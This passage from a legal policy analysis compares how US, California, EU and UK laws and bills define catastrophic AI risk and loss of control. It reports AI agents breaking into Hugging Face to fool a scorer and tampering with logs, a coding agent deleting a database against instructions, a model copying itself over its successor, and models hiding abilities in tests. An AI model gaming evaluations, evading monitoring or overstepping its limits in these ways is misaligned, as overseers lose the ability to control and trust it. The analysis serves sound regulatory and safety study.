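| Latta amendment, "covered artificial intelligence security risk" | No number | No number | "substantially facilitate", "cause" and others | No |
| UK new clause 12, "catastrophic risk" | No number | No number | "causing or contributing to" | No, but a computer system must be compromised |
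| EU AI Act, "systemic risk" | No number | No number | Risk specific to the most advanced models' capabilities | No |
| S. 2938, "adverse AI incident" | No number | No number | "involves" | No |

Both states lowered their casualty threshold to 50 people late in the process. An earlier draft of SB 53 set the minimum at more than 100 people, according to the California State Assembly's analysis, and the original RAISE Act required at least 100, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The $1 billion figure hardly changed, so the implied value of one casualty rose from about $10 million to about $20 million. For comparison, the US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at roughly $13 million when it decides whether a safety rule is worth its cost. Neither ratio is absurd, but lawmakers seem to have reached these thresholds more by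 bargaining than by calculation, since they halved one number and barely changed the other.

The FRONTIER Act sets its minimum at 51 deaths or serious injuries. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the bill, loosely gives the minimum as "50+ deaths or serious injuries", which would include exactly 50.

The Kill Switch Act's minimum is lower than California's in most respects, but it doesn't count injuries. If an AI system caused a chemical leak that seriously injured 60 people, killed nobody and cost $50 million, the harm would exceed California's minimum but not the Act's.

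"Economic damages" is also a wider category than property damage. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers, and the insurance company Parametrix estimated that it cost Fortune 500 companies $5.4 billion. Much of that was lost business. If an AI agent sent out a similar update by mistake, the cost would be far above $100 million, so the House bill would probably cover it. In California it might not count, regardless of cost, because a mistake is neither a cyberattack nor a listed crime, and the agent might never have evaded anyone's control.

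California's requirement of a single incident can also exclude some very large harms. An AI system that stole $5,000 from each of 300,000 people would take $1.5 billion. If a court treated each theft as a separate incident, none would come close to the minimum, but the whole campaign would be well above it if counted as one incident. SB 53 doesn't define "incident", so the court's decision could depend on whether the thefts shared a plan, a target or a piece of software.

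None of the three statutes and bills that use California's numbers provides for regular review of those numbers. SB 53 requires yearly recommendations on its definitions of frontier models and developers, but not on its definition of catastrophic risk. At 3 percent annual inflation, $1 billion in ten years would be worth about $744 million in today's money, so the dollar minimum would slowly become easier to meet.

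### Waiting for harm or predicting it

Setting a high minimum level of harm keeps ordinary failures out of security law. If a chatbot's bad medical advice kills one patient, the family can sue and a health regulator can investigate, so a homeland security department might not add much. Without a minimum, officials could receive so many minor reports that they miss the important ones. But if the law counts only harm that has already happened, a high minimum means waiting for a disaster. A rule based on deaths, for example, would not have covered the Hugging Face break-in.

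SB 53 requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks in advance, but it mostly requires them to report incidents only after harm has occurred. A theft of model weights or a loss of control is a reportable "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can count without an injury if the deception shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The injury requirement largely explains why the Hugging Face break-in may not have been reportable in California. The state's 15-day reporting deadline, like New York's 72-hour one, applies only to events that qualify.

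The remaining kind of incident under California's law is "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". A strict reading requires that more than 50 people actually be hurt or more than $1 billion be lost. A looser reading would also cover a weapon that could have killed hundreds but killed three, because the danger was catastrophic. The looser reading seems more useful for an early warning system, but a company facing a penalty would surely argue for the strict one.

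The FRONTIER Act copies most of this definition but removes the words about death and injury. Developers would have to report any unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or any loss of control, within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had occurred. The bill keeps the 50-person minimum for the risks companies must plan for. Requiring reports even when no one has been hurt seems the better design, since a report burdens a company much less than a shutdown would, and officials can dismiss a false alarm.

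The Kill Switch Act would allow a shutdown order only after the homeland security secretary had determined that a covered incident had occurred. The triggers based on deaths and economic damage require at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The other three triggers, which concern sabotage of a shutdown, concealment and loss of control, have no minimum, so the secretary would not have to wait for deaths if a model had resisted a lawful shutdown.

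Rules based on predicted harm let officials act sooner, but someone has to make the prediction. Under SB 53, large developers set and assess their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, so two companies could test similar models and reach opposite conclusions. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire independent organizations, licensed by the Commerce Department, to assess them at least every six months. The organizations would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. Nobody can calculate this with much confidence for a model that might both speed up cancer research and help someone start an epidemic.

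A minimum can also give odd results when it applies to predictions, because it measures how bad the worst case is and is a poor measure of how much harm to expect. Suppose one model has a 1 percent chance of contributing to an incident that kills 100 people, and another will almost certainly contribute to one that kills 40. The expected number of deaths is one for the first model and about 40 for the second. Yet only the first could pose a catastrophic risk under SB 53, if a court considered a 1 percent chance "material". Other laws would presumably deal with the second model.

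Britain's new clause 12 requires both actual and predicted harm. The minister must reasonably believe that an AI system has caused or contributed to a security or operational compromise of a relevant computer system or network. The compromise must also pose a "catastrophic risk", meaning a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to infrastructure or essential services, significant damage to national security capabilities, or severe, large-scale harm to human life. The minister could therefore act before anyone died, but not on a prediction alone. A drawback is that the clause might never apply to a catastrophe that doesn't start with a compromised computer, such as the release of a pathogen designed with a chatbot's help.

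### "Systemic risk" and "adverse AI incident"

The EU AI Act uses a broader concept than the American statutes, "systemic risk", which is not strictly about security. Such a risk is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must significantly affect the EU market, either because of a model's reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale, for example through the many products that use a model. Discrimination by a widely used model could therefore be a systemic risk even if nobody was physically hurt. The voluntary Code of Practice names four risks that every signatory must assess: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

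The EU act also requires providers of these models to report "serious incidents", a separate concept with no minimum number of victims. An incident counts if it leads "directly or indirectly" to a death or to serious harm to a person's health, property or the environment. A European regulator could therefore receive a report of a fatal accident that falls far short of California's definition of catastrophic risk.

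Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, S. 2938, is broader still. Its definition of an "adverse AI incident" includes loss of control, deception by an AI system, a threat to critical infrastructure, and a "risk of weaponization" by an American adversary. An attempt at any of these also counts. The bill also includes "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets".

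Read literally, the "and" in that phrase requires all three to erode at once, which would exclude a model that destroyed a million jobs but did not erode civil liberties. The sponsors probably meant any one of the three, but the wording could lead to disputes. In *Pulsifer v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court split 6–3 over the meaning of an "and" in a sentencing law.

It is also hard to see how the Energy Department would test a model for this kind of harm. Testers can measure whether a model helps with a cyberattack, but its effect on jobs depends on how many employers adopt it, what they pay for it and what new work appears. That harm would also build up over years, so the word "incident" fits it poorly. The bill uses the definition mainly to decide what its testing program should study. The ban on noncompliant developers applies whether or not the program finds that an adverse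 incident is likely. The definition's breadth may therefore waste some of the testers' time, but it would not by itself get a model banned.

### Help that is also in a textbook

The wording that connects AI to harm matters most when a model gives help that people can get elsewhere. Suppose an attacker kills 60 people with a toxic gas after a frontier model explains how to make it, and a chemistry textbook contains the same explanation.

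SB 53 and the RAISE Act would exclude this risk. Both exempt information that the public can already get in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, their term for a broadly trained, general-purpose model. Even without the exemption, a copied paragraph may not be "expert-level" assistance, and a court could doubt that it materially contributed to the deaths.

Under the Kill Switch Act, the model's conduct must cause the deaths, which is probably a stricter test. In *Burrage v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court considered a drug law that increased a dealer's sentence if death "results from" the drug. The user had taken several drugs, and experts could not say that he would have lived without the dealer's heroin. The Court held that it was not enough for the heroin to contribute to his death; he must also have lived if he had not taken it. A court that read "causes"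 the same way would find that the model did not cause the deaths if the attacker would have used the textbook instead.

Latta's phrase "substantially facilitate" is harder to apply, because the amendment doesn't exempt public information or say what the model's help should be compared with. A model that repeats textbook instructions helps a great deal if the user would otherwise have no instructions, but hardly at all if the user could find the textbook in a library. A company could measure how much a model adds to public sources by giving two groups of volunteers a harmless task of similar difficulty. Both groups would have textbooks and the internet, but only one would have the model. The amendment doesn't require such a test, which is probably acceptable for an antitrust exemption, since the main effect of counting textbook help is that companies may discuss it with each other.

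The case is harder if the model does more than repeat the book. Suppose the attacker's first attempts fail and the model diagnoses why. The diagnosis may rely entirely on published principles, but no textbook contains it. SB 53's exemption covers information that is available in a similar form, so it probably wouldn't cover the diagnosis, and tutoring of this kind could well count as expert-level assistance. This result is sensible because an incompetent attacker may need help correcting mistakes more than secret information.

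The FRONTIER Act replaces "expert-level assistance" with "assistance that is not publicly available". The new wording would cover useful help that falls short of an expert's, but a company could argue that its model's assistance is publicly available if a rival's open-weight model already gives the same help. The bill's separate exemption for public information rules out this argument because it requires a source other than a foundation model. The weapons provision has no such limit, though a court might read one into it. If it didn't, once one open model gave dangerous help, the same help from every later model would fall outside the bill's definition of catastrophic risk.

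## How laws and bills word the loss of human control

Legislators use "loss of control" for events as different as a chatbot ignoring an instruction and a model becoming impossible to switch off. Their definitions differ on whose control matters, whether the test is what the system does or what people can still do about it, and whether someone must be hurt. Drafters also have to decide whether the loss must last and whether officials must prove that the system had a goal or meant to deceive someone.

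### The 2023 executive order

An early American wording appears in the Biden Administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which defined "dual-use foundation models" by their ability to perform seriously dangerous tasks. Its three examples were helping with weapons of mass destruction, automating hacking, and evading human control or oversight "through means of deception or obfuscation". Developers of such models had to report to the government on their training and safety tests.

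Because the order treated evasion as an ability, a model could qualify before it had deceived anyone. The developer's safeguards did not change whether it qualified. This is sensible for early warning, since a government that waits for a model to deceive someone may never learn that it did. But an ability has to show up in tests, and in 2023 there was little evidence that models had this one. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, called the three risks "somewhat speculative" in a 2023 note, although he saw early signs of these abilities in leading models.

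The wording left some doubt about whether the model or a person does the evading. A model that hides its own actions from its developer clearly fits, but "permitting the evasion" could also describe a model that helps a person hide an AI system from a regulator. A model that openly refused to stop would not match the wording, because it would use neither deception nor obfuscation. The examples were only illustrative, though, so an official could still have counted such a model under the definition.

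President Trump's June 2026 order, issued after he revoked Biden's, does not treat an AI system's ability to evade oversight as a national security threat by itself. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a broader shift from AI safety, such as giving models human values, to AI security, such as protecting them from outside attack.

### California's injury requirement

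SB 53 requires developers to report a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone, but it doesn't define "loss of control". Its definition of catastrophic risk, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), refers instead to a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". "Evading" suggests that the model does something, while a company could lose control by locking itself out of its own servers. Courts often assume that different words in one statute have different meanings, so the reporting duty may well cover both evasion by a model and accidents like the lockout.

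The injury requirement was a late addition to the bill. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) describes the July 2025 version, in which loss of control also counted if it damaged people's money or property. In that version, unauthorized copying of a model's weights counted even if it harmed nobody, and a model's deception of its developer counted without any sign of increased catastrophic risk. The committee's September analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), lists the new requirement of actual harm among several changes that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns".

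As a result, a very large escape may go unreported. A model could copy itself to servers in several countries, and its developer could spend a month failing to delete the copies, without anyone suffering the injury that the provision requires. Another provision might apply if the model had deceived its developer while escaping, in a way that showed materially increased catastrophic risk, but a model might not need to deceive anyone to escape through a badly protected connection.

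The law's shortest deadline, which has the same weakness, requires a developer to alert the authorities within 24 hours if a "critical safety incident" poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A loss of control becomes a critical safety incident only after it has injured someone, so a model that is out of control and about to cause its first injury may not trigger this deadline. That is hard to reconcile with the view of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that incident reporting is meant to deal with potential harms "before escalating into catastrophes".

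The drafters could reply that an injury is easy to verify, while "loss of control" alone might force companies to report every malfunction. They could add that large developers must publish how they manage the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms" during internal use, and must send the state summaries of their internal risk assessments, normally every three months. These requirements are a partial answer at best, because a quarterly summary is a poor substitute for prompt notice that a developer has lost control of a model.

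### The seven alternatives in S. 2938

Hawley and Blumenthal's U.S. Senate bill goes to the other extreme. An AI system is in a "loss-of-control scenario" if it does any one of these things:

- behaves contrary to the instructions or programming of its human designers or operators;
- deviates from rules that they set;
- alters operational rules or safety constraints without authorization;
- operates beyond the scope they intended;
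- pursues goals different from the ones they intended;
- subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms;
- "otherwise behaves in an unpredictable manner so as to be harmful to humanity".

Only the last item in the bill's definition mentions harm. If an operator asks for a 200-word summary and the model writes 230 words, it has behaved contrary to its instructions, so the definition literally applies. The items on safety constraints and shutdown mechanisms are much closer to what most people fear, but the bill uses the same label for all of these behaviors.

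The word "otherwise" probably does not make harm to humanity a condition of all seven items, since each item is complete by itself and an "or" connects them. In *Fischer v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court used a list to narrow a catch-all phrase that began with "otherwise". A company arguing that the condition applies to every item would need the catch-all to narrow the list instead.

The definition also gives odd results when a model's designers and operators disagree. For example, a business might tell a model to write fake product reviews when its designers have trained it to refuse. The result is a loss-of-control scenario whether the model writes the reviews, which breaks its designers' rules, or refuses, which disobeys its operator.

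The sponsors can reasonably reply that this definition, like the bill's other broad terms, serves only to collect test data. The bill fines developers at least $1 million a day for staying out of the testing program or for releasing a system without complying with the program, so a developer that complies owes nothing even if its model fails every test.

But a definition without a minimum severity can also distort the data. The program is supposed to measure how likely each system is to cause an adverse incident, and any loss-of-control scenario counts as one. If a model disobeys an instruction once in every 1,000 tasks, the chance of at least one scenario in 5,000 tasks is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 99 percent. A model ten times as reliable reaches the same figure after 50,000 tasks, which is not many for a popular product. On this measure, nearly every system would look almost certain to escape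 human control. The department could avoid this problem by reporting the seven items separately and grading them by severity, which the bill does not prohibit.

The definition could also remain in use after the testing program ends. Within 360 days of enactment, the energy secretary would have to recommend a permanent system of federal oversight, including licensing requirements. If Congress copied the seven alternatives into a licensing law, the reply about data collection would no longer apply.

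### Unintended goals in the AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives bill from Lieu and Moran defines loss of control by what the system is trying to achieve. A covered system must be pursuing something that is "not a goal intended by the developer or operator". The bill gives four examples:

- disobeying the developer or operator in a context that involves critical infrastructure or is otherwise "high-stakes";
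- changing operational rules or safety restrictions without authorization;
- subverting a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- gaining unauthorized access to its own weights.

The overlong summary would no longer count as simple disobedience, because the stakes are low. But the bill doesn't define "high-stakes", and the four examples don't limit the general definition. A model that padded its summaries because longer ones earned better ratings in training might still be pursuing an unintended goal.

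The bill also leaves unclear whether its examples count when the system is pursuing an intended goal. An agent told to finish a software update by morning might disable its shutdown mechanism so that nobody can interrupt it. A strict reading would not treat this as a loss-of-control scenario, because the agent is pursuing the goal its operator gave it, even though the operator can no longer stop it. On a looser reading, subverting the mechanism is enough. The looser reading fits the bill's purpose much better, and a drafter could ensure that reading by making the examples separate alternatives.

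Two of the bill's other triggers would cover part of this gap. One applies when a system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down, but only after someone has given such an instruction. The other applies when a system conceals itself from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism. If the agent openly disabled the shutdown mechanism before anyone tried to use it, neither trigger would clearly apply.

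The phrase "developer or operator" is also ambiguous when the two want different things. It could mean that neither intended the goal, or that at least one did not.

| Case | Who intended the goal? | Loss of control if neither must have intended it | Loss of control if one person's lack of intention is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent starts mining cryptocurrency on its own | Nobody | Yes | Yes |
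| A customer directs an agent to break into a hospital | Operator only | No | Yes |
| A developer secretly trains a model to promote the developer's products to its customers' clients | Developer only | No | Yes |
| An agent books a flight as asked | Both | No | No |

The narrower reading seems more natural in English. It also keeps misuse separate from loss of control, since the customer who attacks a hospital is still in control of the agent. But it would not help a business if the developer had given the model a hidden purpose. The broader reading would, but it would also make every serious breach of a developer's terms of service a loss of control.

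Even one party's intention can be hard to establish. A developer may intend little more than for its general-purpose model to help customers lawfully, and its employees may disagree about the details. Operators often give vague instructions. If a manager asks an agent to cut storage costs and it deletes the backups, the agent could be described as pursuing either an unintended goal or the intended goal by an unwelcome method. The bill doesn't distinguish goals from the steps toward them. Counting every step as a goal would make most serious errors losses of control, but counting none would exclude from the general definition an agent that disables its shutdown mechanism to finish an update.

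The sponsors might answer that officials can look at written instructions, contracts and the developer's published rules, as courts do in contract disputes. They could also point out that any emergency order must be proportionate to the incident, so a trivial incident couldn't justify a shutdown. That protects companies from extreme orders, but the duty to report within 15 days applies to every covered incident, however trivial. The bill does forgive minor violations that a company corrects within 30 days of discovering them, which would help one that had overlooked reporting a trivial incident.

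All of this applies only outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". The bill defines red-teaming as adversarial testing in a controlled environment that simulates real conditions, but it doesn't define "structured testing" or specify whether a model that breaks out of a test still counts as being tested. SB 53 has a much narrower exclusion, which applies only to the provision on deception, and only if the evaluation was designed to provoke that behavior.

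### Tests based on what people can still do

The European wording focuses on what people can do, not on how the system behaves. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code, describes loss of control as the risk of humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It lists possible causes, including deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in the model's goals. But a company can recognize the risk without identifying the cause. People also lose the ability to shut down a model if an ordinary software bug makes the shutdown command fail.

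An ability test can also cover passive loss of control, in which people stop supervising a system that has done nothing to resist them. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, contrast this with active loss, in which the system undermines human control. In a passive case, a bank might let AI agents run so much of its payment system that nobody on its staff could take over. If the agents had followed every instruction and pursued only the bank's goals, the two American bills would probably not apply. The European wording might apply, depending on whether the bank still has the "ability" to control agents that it can switch off only by stopping all payments.

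But ability is harder to observe than behavior, which usually leaves records. A developer may not discover that it can't shut a model down until it tries, so an ability test works best with regular drills. "Reliably" also needs a standard. A shutdown command that works 99 times in 100 is good enough for a writing assistant but probably not for agents that run a power grid. Under the code, companies set their own criteria for acceptable risk.

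Latta's amendment also uses an ability test, covering AI with the potential to "substantially reduce" the ability of certain people to oversee or stop it. The text lists nine kinds of people and bodies, from developers and users to auditors and government agencies, and eight things they might do, from evaluating a system to terminating it. The potential for a substantial reduction in any one of the 72 combinations is enough. For instance, a model that behaved better whenever it recognized a test could reduce an evaluator's ability to evaluate it, even if its developer could switch it off at any time.

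The definition applies only if the person or body losing control has "authority or responsibility" for the activity in question. This usefully excludes a stranger who can't switch off somebody else's model, but it also makes the definition depend on other laws. If no statute lets a federal agency shut down a model, the agency has no relevant authority for the model to undermine. A model that resisted a government shutdown would then meet the definition only if someone else with authority, such as the developer, couldn't stop it either.

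Both "losing" and "reduce" imply that somebody had control to begin with. A developer that has published a model's weights can't switch off other people's copies, but the AI didn't cause that. The European wording fits this case a little better because it doesn't require the AI to be the cause.

China's official guidance also addresses loss of human control. An influential standards body published the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 in September 2025, and Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, see growing concern in it about loss of control. The framework introduced a governance principle on the subject, according to China Daily (2025). Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, described its core objective as keeping technology under human control. Such a principle gives regulators and companies an aim,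 but by itself it doesn't specify which events companies must report or when officials may step in.

### Whose control matters

The table compares the six Western texts. It leaves out duration because none of them requires the loss to last.

| Text | Whose control | What the test examines | Must harm follow? | Goals or deceit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | "Human" control, with no person named | What the model is able to do | No | Deception or obfuscation, in an example |
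| SB 53, "critical safety incident" | Not defined; the developer's in the provision on deception | An event | Death or injury, except for deception | Deceptive techniques, in one provision |
| EU Code of Practice | "Humans", with no person named | People's ability | No | Only as possible causes |
| S. 2938 | Designers' or operators' | Behavior and goals | Only in the last of seven alternatives | Unintended goals; separate item on scheming |
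| AI Kill Switch Act | Developer's or operator's | Behavior and goals | No | Unintended goals; concealed "intention" |
| Latta amendment | Nine kinds of people and bodies, including government | People's ability | No | Only as possible means |

Most of these texts give little weight to users. SB 53 mentions them in its definition of catastrophic risk, but its provision on deception covers only deception of the developer. A model that misled a hospital, but not its developer, about its own monitoring system would fall outside that provision. The House bill refers separately to an "operator or user" when it requires companies to give notice of an order, so a person who only types questions into a chatbot is probably not an operator, and that person's intentions don't count.

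The texts say almost nothing about the state's control over AI, which is surprising given that they concern national security. Only the Latta amendment includes government bodies among those whose ability to control the AI matters. Under S. 2938, a model that obeyed its developer perfectly would not be out of control, even if the developer was defying a court order. The House bill might cover that case. Its trigger for interference with a lawful shutdown instruction doesn't require the interference to come from the AI, so an employee who ignored the order could be enough.

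The European code refers to "humans" in general, without specifying whose control counts. This causes difficulty if thieves steal a model, because they can direct, modify and shut down their copy. The copy is then still under human control, even though the thieves have no right to it. The code deals with theft in its rules on securing weights, and its drafters may have seen no need to cover it twice.

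### Harm and duration

Barrett and colleagues explain that some researchers regard loss of control as a harm in itself, while the more common view is that it is a dangerous condition that may lead to harm. California's reporting rule makes sense under neither view, because it requires a report only after the danger has injured someone. American aviation rules are a better model. They require an aircraft's operator to notify the National Transportation Safety Board immediately of a malfunction in the flight controls, even if the plane lands safely and nobody is hurt.

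The EU code comes closer to this. Its signatories normally have to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. Such breaches include "(self-)exfiltration" of weights, in which the model itself or an unauthorized person accesses the weights or moves them out of secure storage. The deadline for reporting a death is ten days, so the code treats an escaped model as more urgent in at least this respect.

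A company could still object that it need not report an escaped copy that had done nothing yet, because the EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" by the harm it causes and the act's definitions prevail over the code's. The code expressly mentions self-exfiltration, which suggests that its drafters expected a report, but they could have made this clear. They also defined a "near miss" as a serious incident that could have occurred but didn't. A company includes data on near misses when it reports a serious incident, but a near miss alone doesn't trigger the reporting deadlines.

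Leaving out duration makes every definition broader. An agent that ignores a stop command for four seconds while it finishes saving a file might meet the definition in some of these texts. Some researchers reserve "loss of control" for cases with no clear way to regain it. A law that did the same would exclude trivial cases, but officials would have to predict that recovery was impossible at the moment when they most needed to act. The EU code treats irreversibility as a factor that can contribute to a systemic risk, not as a requirement. A law could also require a report after any significant loss of control, however short, but allow a shutdown order only if the loss was continuing or likely to recur.

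### Proving that a machine meant it

Several of the American texts use words that normally describe a person's state of mind. S. 2938 defines "scheming behavior" as behavior "to deceive human designers or operators", for example by hiding the system's true capabilities and objectives. The House bill refers to a system concealing "a capability, intention, or action". SB 53 covers cases in which a model uses deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring.

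The legislators had some evidence to support this language. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cited experiments in which models losing at chess sometimes hacked the opposing program, and one in which a model facing replacement copied itself over its successor. It also quoted the state's expert working group, which warned that capable systems might learn to deceive to achieve their objectives. The committee acknowledged that experts disagree considerably about the size of the risk and that most of this evidence came from research settings.

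Such a purpose is hard to prove. A model might solve 40 of 100 hacking problems when the instructions mention a test, and 70 of 100 similar problems when they don't. A gap that large would almost never arise by chance, so the difference in behavior is real. But the model may be hiding its ability, or the more realistic instructions may help it work better. Testers could try many versions of the instructions to separate the two explanations. They could also read the reasoning that the model writes as it works, which is useful but not decisive, as Anthropic's second assessment of its models' break-ins showed.

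The EU code mostly avoids the problem by defining deception by its effects, as behavior that "systematically" produces false beliefs in others. The 30-point gap would probably qualify, whatever its cause, if it recurred and led testers to underestimate the model. But the definition can also cover honest mistakes, such as a model always giving the wrong date for a battle, which people wouldn't normally call deception. The code lists a tendency to "hallucinate", or make things up, as a separate source of risk, so its drafters presumably didn't mean to equate it with deception.

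Its list of model tendencies includes "lawlessness", which is defined in another way that avoids a mental element: the model acts without reasonable regard for the legal duties that a person in its position would have. A regulator could apply this much as courts apply negligence law, by comparing conduct with a standard, without having to decide whether the model knew or wanted anything. The list is less consistent elsewhere, putting "power-seeking" and "colluding" in quotation marks, perhaps because its drafters were uneasy about using such words for software.

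The American wordings may be less troublesome in practice than they seem. The House bill lists capability, intention and action as alternatives, so the homeland security secretary could rely on a concealed action, such as deleting a log, without mentioning intention. Unlike a prosecutor, the secretary also wouldn't have to prove anything beyond reasonable doubt, and courts usually defer to an agency's factual findings if the evidence reasonably supports them.

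The bill's general definition of loss of control always requires determining what goal the system was pursuing. Congress could improve it by dropping the word "goal" and instead covering a system that takes a significant action prohibited by the developer's written rules or the operator's instructions, and that continues or repeats the action after someone tries to stop it. This would leave out a system that hid its actions so well that nobody tried to stop it, so the bill would still need its separate trigger for concealment.

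## Testing the loss-of-control definitions on real and imagined cases

Researchers disagree about what "loss of control" means almost as much as legislators do. Some reserve the phrase for disasters that would be nearly impossible to undo, while others apply it to everyday failures. Both views help in judging how the legal definitions handle particular cases.

### What researchers mean by control

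The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has one of the strictest definitions. It defines loss of control as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating "outside of anyone's control" when regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The 2025 edition required "no clear path to regaining control". The new wording makes clear that the definition also covers cases where a country has a clear path but taking it would be extremely expensive, such as shutting down all its data centers.

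The Safety Report adds that an AI system could cause such a scenario only if it had the necessary abilities, a tendency to use them against human control, and an environment that gave it the opportunity. In February 2026, the experts thought that agents still could not work alone for long periods. That judgment was outdated by July, when OpenAI's agents, according to METR, spent several days on a coordinated effort to trick their scorer. But nobody has reported that OpenAI needed extreme measures to stop them.

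Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, studied what writers have in mind when they discuss loss of control. They reviewed 130 works and kept scenarios that fit at least one of four definitions, including those in S. 2938, the EU code and the 2025 Safety Report. Only 12 of the 40 remaining scenarios were concrete enough for a rough estimate of economic cost. Four of the 12 ended in human extinction, and the others included pandemics, infrastructure failures and a war.

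The researchers rated each scenario by severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to stop the AI from doing more harm and to interrupt the harm already under way. They then proposed three degrees:

- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain.
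- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

A threshold of $1.4 billion separates Deviation from Bounded loss of control. It is based on a 2011 assessment in which the Department of Homeland Security and other agencies worked out what makes an event national in scale. Their threshold for a cyberattack on data was $1 billion, which Stix and colleagues adjusted for inflation. The threshold for hurricanes, floods and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure was $100 million, so using that figure instead would have put the line much lower.

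The 12 scenarios don't help much to choose between these figures. Even the least costly scenario comes to about $30 billion, more than 20 times the threshold, so any threshold below that amount would have classified them the same way. Stix and colleagues infer that "loss of control" doesn't cover smaller events because none of the scenarios describe one. This is weak evidence, because people who write about catastrophic risk have little reason to describe minor failures.

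The researchers acknowledge that cost is an imperfect measure and that their boundaries are approximate. They also suspect that extinction is overrepresented because its cost is unusually easy to calculate. A more serious limitation is that they used the same cost estimate for severity and persistence, since the scenarios contained too little detail to separate them. All 12 points therefore lie on one diagonal line, and the graph shows only one quantity. Severity and persistence can differ greatly. For example, a model that copied itself to hundreds of servers and then did nothing would be very hard to stop, but it would count as only a deviation if classified by cost.

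Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, start from what people want to achieve. They define control as the ability to set plausible goals, whose outcome isn't already certain, and reliably achieve them. It requires four things:

- people can set goals and change them;
- they have a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening;
- they have enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way;
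- the parts of their system have goals that fit together.

If any of these fails, people can lose control even though no AI has gained it. The researchers conclude that people can lose control to systems far below superintelligence, and that this has long been possible.

This definition is too broad to trigger a legal duty, since it would cover a driver whose navigation app leads to the wrong town. It works better as a checklist for legal definitions, which often leave unclear who loses control or at what level. Chin and colleagues treat control as always belonging to a particular person or group and existing at a particular level. For example, a company can lose control of one AI agent while remaining in control of its business.

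### Five cases under five texts

The table shows whether each case counts as loss of control under the two federal bills, California's SB 53, the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) and the Safety Report. It assumes the model is large enough and the company rich enough for each law to apply.

| Case | S. 2938 | AI Kill Switch Act | SB 53 | EU code | Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
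| Agents break into Hugging Face | Yes | Probably, if the testing exclusion ended when they got out | No, but perhaps reportable as deception | Yes if read literally, doubtful in context | No |
| A coding agent deletes a company's database | Yes | Unclear | Only if someone is hurt | Yes if read literally, doubtful in context | No |
| A model hides an ability during a test | Yes | No, because of the testing exclusion | No, but perhaps reportable as deception | Possibly | No |
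| A thief runs stolen weights exactly as the thief wishes | Yes, if the use breaks the designers' rules | Depends on "developer or operator" | No, but reportable as theft of weights if someone is hurt | No | No |
| A society slowly hands decisions to AI | No | No | No | Possibly | Fits the wording, but the authors set such cases aside |

S. 2938, a U.S. Senate bill, covers the Hugging Face break-in on several grounds, because the agents broke rules, exceeded their intended scope and got around barriers. It has no exclusion for testing. Whether the Kill Switch Act covers the break-in depends partly on what the agents were trying to do. If they wanted solutions that would help them pass, as OpenAI first said, they were arguably pursuing the intended goal by forbidden means. If they mainly wanted to fool the scorer, as METR concluded, nobody at OpenAI intended that goal. A company's legal duties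 shouldn't depend on a dispute about the motives of software.

METR also found that the agents tried to tamper with logs. These attempts could count under the House bill as subverting a monitoring mechanism, and they are the best argument that the break-in was reportable in California. SB 53's provision on deception excludes evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior", but OpenAI had designed its evaluation to elicit hacking rather than deception. The state would still have to show that the deception demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk, and OpenAI could reply that the agents were only cheating on a test.

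Under the EU code, OpenAI had clearly lost the ability to "reliably direct" its agents. Stix and colleagues argue against reading those words in isolation, because the code treats loss of control as a systemic risk, and a systemic risk must have a significant impact on the EU market. They are probably right about what the drafters meant. OpenAI could still shut the agents down, but that was of little use while nobody knew they needed stopping. In Chin and colleagues' terms, the company could intervene but its sensing had failed, since the attack peaked about a week before the security alarm.

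In the database case, which is also real, a coding agent wiped a company's production database in 2025 after its user had told it not to change anything. S. 2938 would put this in the same category as the break-in. The agent was probably still trying to do its job, so its disobedience might count under the Kill Switch Act only on a loose reading, and only if the database was a "high-stakes" context. In California, deleting a shop's sales records would not be reportable, but deleting a hospital's records would be if it injured a patient.

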